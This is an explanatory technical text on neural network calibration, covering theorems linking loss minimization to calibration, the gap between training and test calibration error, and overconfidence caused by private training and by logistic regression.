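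| Gradient descent may find the function | A guarantee for some networks with one hidden layer, on well-separated classes | The same holds for deep networks on ordinary data |

A few extra layers can easily represent a smooth function of a single number. If such a function could noticeably lower the loss of a state-of-the-art network, its developers could have added those layers and retrained to get a better network. The authors describe this as an intuition that rests on strong assumptions, including that the developers can train the last layers optimally.

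They also turn it into a procedure. It finds the model of a given size with the lowest squared loss, then does the same for models larger by the amount needed to represent any allowed κ. It stops when the larger model's loss is lower by no more than α, and the smaller model then has a smooth calibration error of at most √α. Since the loss lies between 0 and 1, it can fall by more than α at most 1/α times. With α = 0.01, the search therefore ends within 100 enlargements, with an error of at most 0.1. The procedure requires the exact minimum at each size, which nobody can compute for large networks.

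*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result that doesn't need a search. Multicalibration requires calibration overall and within many groups of cases, which here are the groups that a network with k nodes can pick out. For all but at most (k + 2)/α network sizes, the network with the lowest squared loss on the population has a multicalibration error of at most √α. With k = 98 and α = 0.01, there are at most 10,000 exceptions, or 1% of the sizes up to a million nodes, and the error at the other sizes is at most 0.1. The reason is again that the lowest possible loss can't fall by α very often as networks grow, so for most sizes, adding k + 2 nodes would hardly reduce the loss. Since those nodes are enough to correct any error that a k-node network can detect, any such error must already be small. The paper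 states that the theorem is about what networks can represent and doesn't cover training by gradient descent.

**Regularized minimization.** Suppose training minimizes the squared loss plus a penalty of λ times the model's complexity, measured for example by its number of layers. Suppose also that applying any allowed κ to a model gives another model in the family and adds at most 1 to its complexity. The minimizer f then has a post-processing gap of at most λ. If some κ lowered the loss of f by more than λ, the penalty would increase by at most λ, so the total would fall and f would not be the minimizer. Setting λ = 0.0004 therefore guarantees a smooth calibration error of at most 0.02.

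This proof is complete, but its link to deep learning is a hypothesis. Many theorists suspect that gradient descent favours simple networks, as if it were minimising a penalised loss, but nobody has identified the penalty. The proof also requires that the penalty increase only slightly when κ is applied.

Some common models fail the requirement that the family allow the adjustments. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, checked it for kernel methods, which predict from weighted similarities to the training cases. If similarity is measured with the Laplace kernel, the requirement holds when the input is a single number, as in recalibration, but not with more inputs. With the Gaussian kernel, it fails in both settings. They also prove a weaker guarantee without this requirement, for training on a finite sample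 with an ordinary penalty on the size of the solution. But the bound is loose. For these two kernels and a million training cases, even the best choice of penalty guarantees only that the smooth calibration error is below about 0.38.

**Gradient descent.** The third suggestion is that gradient descent may be able to easily change a deep network's weights so that the network computes κ(f(x)) instead of f(x). If so, training would already have made any such improvement before it ends. The authors call this conjecture informal and speculative. The extension to language models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* relies on a similar assumption about pretraining.

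Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, prove that if a network with one hidden layer is wide enough and has enough training cases, gradient descent reaches a small smooth calibration error and a small error rate at some step of training. They assume that the features the network starts with separate the two training classes by a clear margin. They also bound the smooth calibration error by the average of |y − f(x)|, which is small only if the network gives nearly every case a probability close to its actual label. The guarantee therefore covers networks that are calibrated because they are almost always right, so it does not apply to a task such as predicting cancer survival, where a good network should often output 0.7.

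### The population and the training sample

The expectations in the theorem are over the population, the full distribution of cases on which the predictor will be used, but training minimizes the loss on a sample. If applied to the training sample instead, the theorem guarantees calibration only on that sample. A network that has memorized its training labels has a training loss close to 0, so applying a function to its output cannot lower that loss much, but the network may be badly overconfident on new cases.

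Błasiok and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that training minimizes the population loss directly. They consider this reasonable when data is plentiful, as when a language model sees each document only once. They also use the distinction between training loss and population loss to reconcile their theory with the 2017 results. The earlier image classifiers fitted small data sets completely, so smooth adjustments to their predictions might still have lowered the loss on new images even though the training loss was low.

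The theorem applies however a predictor came to have a small gap. A network trained with focal loss, which is not proper, can have a small gap for squared loss on the population, and its smooth calibration error is then small too. A network trained with cross-entropy has no guarantee if its gap on the population is large. Researchers can look for such a gap by measuring how much recalibration lowers the loss on held-out data, as V-ECE does. A clear drop from an allowed adjustment shows that the network is miscalibrated, but finding no drop rules out only an improvement from the kinds of adjustment they tried. The theorem covers only two classes, though its authors expect it to extend to more.

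## Calibration on training data and on new data

A network trained with cross-entropy is usually well calibrated on its training cases by the end of training. Much of the overconfidence measured on new cases comes from the gap between the network's behaviour on training cases and on new ones. The gap is small if the network sees each case only once, and can be large if it goes through a small data set many times. This gap explains a good part of the overconfidence in the 2017 study, but not the underconfidence that Hekler and colleagues found in 2025.

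### Splitting the error in two

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, start from the inequality

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|.

This is true of any two non-negative numbers, so the substance lies in what they claim about each term for networks trained with cross-entropy. They claim that training ECE is close to 0 in most settings and throughout training, even while the network still misclassifies many training cases. They also claim that the calibration gap is no larger than the generalization gap in error rates:

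|test ECE − training ECE| ≤ |test error − training error|.

A network with an error rate of 3% on its training cases and 8% on new ones, and a training ECE of 0.5%, should therefore have a test ECE of at most 5.5%. The paper states both claims informally and says that neither is universally true.

Błasiok and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent already makes any simple adjustment that would lower the training loss. If they are right, we would expect a low training ECE.

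### Ten thousand images reused, or a million used once

The main experiments use CIFAR-5m, a collection of about 6 million artificial images generated by a model trained on CIFAR-10 and labelled by another network. Carrell and colleagues kept only the cars and trucks, which gave them a two-class problem with far more images than CIFAR-10 has. They trained a small Vision Transformer in two runs of equal length that differed only in whether images were reused. The first run went through the same 10,000 images 100 times, and the second used 10,000 new images each time, for a total of a million.

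With reused images, training went through three stages:

| Point in training | Test error | Training ECE | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 608 | still above 20% | below 0.05 | below 0.05 |
| Batch 992 | falling | falling | rising, with most confidences at 0.9 or more |
| Batch 4,032 | settled | close to 0 | close to the test error |

The network trained on fresh images had a test ECE that stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of test errors. The two runs had similar test ECEs until about batch 500, when the test ECE of the network trained on reused images began to diverge from the other's.

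Carrell and colleagues also trained networks on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images. Networks trained on fewer images made more errors on new ones, and their final test ECE rose almost linearly with their test error. The bound on the calibration gap held throughout training for ResNets, DenseNets, AlexNet, MLP-Mixers, Vision Transformers and plain convolutional networks. Experiments with ten classes and 25,000 images gave similar results.

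The comparison is well controlled but covers a limited setting. The images are small, the labels came from another network, and the researchers turned off data augmentation so that the networks could easily fit their training sets. Training usually includes augmentation, which makes repeated images less alike and should make the gap smaller.

### When confidence reaches 1

Suppose a network fits every training label and drives its confidence to 1, on new cases as well as old ones. Its training error and training ECE are then 0, and its test ECE equals its test error. Here is an example with 10,000 test cases:

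| Output f(x) | Cases | Share positive | Gap | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 94% | 0.06 | 300 |
| 0 | 5,000 | 10% | 0.10 | 500 |

The ECE is ½ × 0.06 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.08, which equals the error rate of 800/10,000, or 8%. Each wrong prediction adds 1/10,000 to the ECE, because the network gave the true label a probability of 0. The number of bins doesn't affect the ECE as long as 0 and 1 fall in separate bins.

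In practice, networks approach this limit but don't reach it. Carrell and colleagues suggest that their network fell short because of limited training time, a learning rate still above zero, and binning. The ECE of the 110-layer ResNet from 2017 was at most about three quarters of its error rate. The Llama model fine-tuned on difficult school science questions came closer, with an ECE that was 92% of its error rate.

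The limiting case weakens some of the evidence for the bound. Once a network has fitted its training set with near certainty, the bound reduces to test ECE being at most the test error. Any network that is overconfident in every bin satisfies this, because confidence can't exceed 1. The runs with fresh images are a better test. Early in training, they had a test error above 20% and almost no generalization gap, so an ECE of 0.15 was arithmetically possible but would have violated the bound.

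The bound is also only an upper limit, so a network with a large generalization gap can have a large test ECE but doesn't have to. Temperature scaling can remove most of a network's test ECE without changing its training and test error rates, and therefore its generalization gap.

### Training ECE is not always close to zero

Morosini and colleagues tracked ECE while training a network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. ECE on the training data started low, rose, and fell again late in training. The low starting value means little because an untrained network with ten classes typically gives each one a probability near 0.1 and is right about 10% of the time. The rise in the middle is harder to reconcile with the claim that training ECE stays close to 0 throughout.

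They found that training ECE rose and fell with the curvature of the training loss, meaning how sharply the loss bends in its steepest direction. Curvature limits the step size that training can use. If the loss is ½aw² and the step size is η, each step multiplies w by 1 − ηa, so the steps overshoot by more and more once a exceeds 2/η. Training ECE peaked around the time the network reached this unstable region. These are the correlations over the course of training, averaged over four learning rates:

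| Optimizer | Curvature and training ECE | Curvature and test ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SAM, which seeks low curvature | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

Curvature and training ECE both rise and then fall, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. SAM kept curvature lower than ordinary gradient descent did, but its training ECE peaked at a similar value, so low curvature is not enough for good calibration.

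For the end of training they prove a more exact result. Let m be a case's margin, the logit of its true class minus the largest other logit. If every training case has a positive margin and there are K classes, then

(1/K) · average of e^(−m) ≤ training ECE ≤ (K − 1) · average of e^(−m).

All predictions are correct at that point, so the training ECE is 1 minus the average confidence. With two classes and a margin of 3 for every case, it is 0.047, and with a margin of 6 it is 0.0025. A training ECE near 0 then results from fitting the labels with large logits, and does not show whether the probabilities are right for new cases.

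Muon is the clearest example. The small network's near-perfect calibration on its training images came with unusually large margins there, and did not carry over to test images. The contrast was less extreme when they trained a 20-layer ResNet:

| Optimizer | Training accuracy | Training ECE | Test accuracy | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 100.0% | 0.000 | 75.2% | 0.081 |
| AdamW | 100.0% | 0.000 | 80.7% | 0.061 |
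| Muon | 99.5% | 0.003 | 80.3% | 0.065 |
| SAM | 100.0% | 0.006 | 85.0% | 0.020 |

Muon's test ECE was no worse than SGD's here. The test figures come from the step with the lowest validation loss, but the training figures appear to come from the end of the run, so the finished networks were probably more overconfident than the table shows. When the researchers added penalties that favour margins that survive small changes to the image, Muon's training ECE rose slightly, from 0.003 to 0.008, while its test ECE fell from 0.065 to 0.019.

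The claim about training ECE also depends on the loss. Morosini and colleagues used squared error to train networks to bring the logit of the correct class to 1 and the others to 0. With ten classes, softmax turns those logits into a confidence of e/(e + 9), or 0.23, so a network that fits all the training labels this way has a training ECE of about 0.77. The ECE is high because they applied squared error to logits. They attribute it to squared error not being a proper loss, but squared error is proper when applied to probabilities.

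### Private training: overconfidence without memorization

A network can also become overconfident without memorizing its training cases. Differentially private training limits how much any single case can influence the finished model, which leaves little room for memorization. In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove that, for any quantity between 0 and 1 computed from such a model and a case, the average over training cases differs from the average over new cases by at most about (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), where a smaller ε means stricter privacy. They extend the argument to calibration. The bound is 0.05 for ε = 0.1, but 0.999 for ε = 8, a common choice in practice. A bound of 0.999 guarantees almost nothing, because the two averages can never differ by more than 1.

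Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, fine-tuned RoBERTa with ε = 8 and found that its ECE was higher than after ordinary training on all four of their text tasks. These are the results on the three tasks with two classes:

| Task | Error, private | ECE, private | Error, ordinary | ECE, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 15.0% | 14.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
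| Are two questions duplicates? | 13.2% | 13.0% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Is a film review positive? | 10.8% | 10.5% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The private networks were almost exactly at the limit where ECE equals the error rate, even though private training is meant to prevent memorization. Zhang and colleagues found the same overconfidence in a logistic regression with only two inputs, which has almost no capacity to memorize. Private training gave it about the same accuracy as ordinary training but pushed its confidences towards 0 and 1.

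They trace the problem mainly to clipping, which caps how strongly each case can pull on the weights. Suppose 100 cases look identical and 90 of them are positive. With cross-entropy, each case pulls on the logit with strength |y − f(x)|. At an output of 0.9, the positives pull up with 90 × 0.1 = 9 and the negatives pull down with 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the output stays at 0.9. If clipping caps every pull at 0.1, the negatives pull down with only 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the output rises until the positives' total pull also falls to 1, at about 0.989. Clipping removes the heavy penalty for confident mistakes that keeps cross-entropy calibrated. In this example, the outputs are too high even for the training cases, without any overfitting.

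### Overconfidence with fewer parameters than cases

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression is overconfident even when it has far fewer parameters than training cases and the data follow the logistic model exactly. So overconfidence doesn't always come from having more parameters than training cases and memorizing the labels, which is a common explanation for it in neural networks.

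In their setting, each case has d inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its true probability is σ(w*·x) for some fixed weights w*. Someone fits logistic regression to n cases without any penalty on the weights. As d and n grow with a small, fixed ratio d/n, the cases with output p above 0.5 are positive less often than p, by about

C_p · d/n, where C_p is always positive.

For true weights of length 1, their general expression reduces to

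C_p ≈ p(1 − p) · [5.89 · log(p/(1 − p)) + 2.42 · (2p − 1)].

With 100 cases per input, so that d/n = 0.01, this gives:

| Output p | C_p | Share positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.593 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 0.687 |
| 0.8 | 1.54 | 0.785 |
| 0.9 | 1.34 | 0.887 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.987 |

This happens because the fitted weight vector has the wrong length and direction. At d/n = 0.01, it is about 3% too long and points about 12 degrees away from w*. The wrong direction would make the classifier too confident even if the length were right, because the output depends only on the part of x that lies along the fitted weights, while the true probability also depends on a part that the classifier ignores. Neither error is visible in the training loss, because the fitted weights minimize that loss and no temperature other than 1 could lower it. A temperature slightly above 1 would, however, lower the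 loss on new cases.

The result is consistent with a gap between calibration on training data and on new data, but in the formula the systematic error depends on d/n, the ratio of inputs to training cases, rather than on model size alone. A model with 10 inputs and 1,000 cases has the same ratio as one with 1,000 inputs and 100,000 cases, so the formula predicts no more systematic error for the larger model. With very few inputs, though, chance matters more than this systematic effect. Bai and colleagues note that if d stays fixed while n grows, the error at a given output is about equally likely to be in either direction.

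The theorem has other exceptions. A penalty on large weights generally reduces the overconfidence, as long as it doesn't make the direction of the weights much less accurate. The sigmoid's shape also matters, because it flattens steadily above 0.5. Bai and colleagues replaced it with a curve close to ½ + (z − sin z)/(4π), which steepens just above 0.5 before flattening, and used a matching loss. The fitted classifier was underconfident, but only for outputs between 0.5 and 0.51. No such curve can produce underconfidence everywhere, because it has to level off before it reaches 1.

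They also fitted logistic regression to 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs from five classes, with 3,072 inputs each. The fitted model was overconfident on the real labels, and more so on artificial labels drawn from a logistic model. The theorem does not cover deep networks, whose number of parameters is a poor measure of how much they can memorize.

### Proved limits on the gap

For more general models, researchers have proved upper limits instead of exact values. Futami and Nitanda show that, with high probability, the smooth calibration error on new data is at most the error on the training data plus a term that grows with the richness of the family of predictors and shrinks with the number of training cases. This limit is a proved counterpart of the split that Carrell and colleagues use, but its constants make it very loose. For a family of N predictors and n training cases, the main term is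 24 · √(log N / n). With a million training cases, this term reaches 0.1 for a network with just 25 weights, each limited to two values.

*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) bounds the expected gap between binned ECE on training data and on new data, for two classes. The bound depends on the training algorithm, because it grows with how much someone could learn from the measured ECEs about which cases were used for training. Even if they could learn nothing, the bound is √(8B · log 2 / n) for B bins and n cases, which is 0.087 for 27 bins and 20,000 cases. That is tighter, but still larger than many of the calibration errors that separate one study from another.

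### From many passes to one

When a network is trained on each case only once, its loss on that case just before the update is a fair estimate of its loss on new data. Training then directly lowers the loss on the population, and the network has no repeated labels to memorize. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as the reason newer image classifiers, trained on far more data, were better calibrated than those of 2017.

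This account fits the 2017 results well. Training on CIFAR-100 reused a small set of images hundreds of times, and the deep ResNet trained this way had three times the ECE of the one trained on ImageNet, at a similar error rate. The account also fits language models, which are usually well calibrated after pretraining on huge collections of text but can become very overconfident after several passes through a small set of questions.

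This account fits the 2021 image classifiers less well. Developers pretrained many of them on very large collections, but then fine-tuned them on ImageNet, the data set on which the researchers measured calibration, and this fine-tuning reused images. The number of pretraining images also had no consistent effect on ECE in the 2021 study, so it can't be the main reason why some families of these networks were better calibrated than others. This result doesn't refute the account, because all the networks had the same fine-tuning data and the researchers compared them after temperature scaling, which removes most of the overconfidence that the account is meant to explain.

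### Underconfident networks

Fitting repeated labels too closely makes a network overconfident, so it can't explain why recent image classifiers are underconfident. The ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues tested had an ECE of 9.4% and an error rate of 13.8%. If it had fitted all its training labels, those figures would satisfy the bound on the gap. But the explanation behind the bound would still be wrong, because a network that fitted all its labels would have confidences near 1 and so be overconfident.

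A more likely explanation is that these networks are also underconfident on their training images. Label smoothing and mixup train a network towards targets below 1, so its training ECE need not be close to 0. For example, with two classes and smoothing of 0.1, a network that matches its targets classifies every training case correctly with a confidence of 0.95, so its training ECE is 0.05.

A generalization gap can improve the calibration of a network that is underconfident on its training images. Suppose the network has 96% accuracy and 80% average confidence on training images, and 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence on new ones. Its underconfidence shrinks from 16 points to 9 because accuracy falls by more than confidence does. Measuring ConvNeXt's average confidence on its own training images, without augmentation, would test whether its underconfidence comes from the training recipe.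 If that confidence is well below the training accuracy, the cause is the recipe and not the difference between old and new images.
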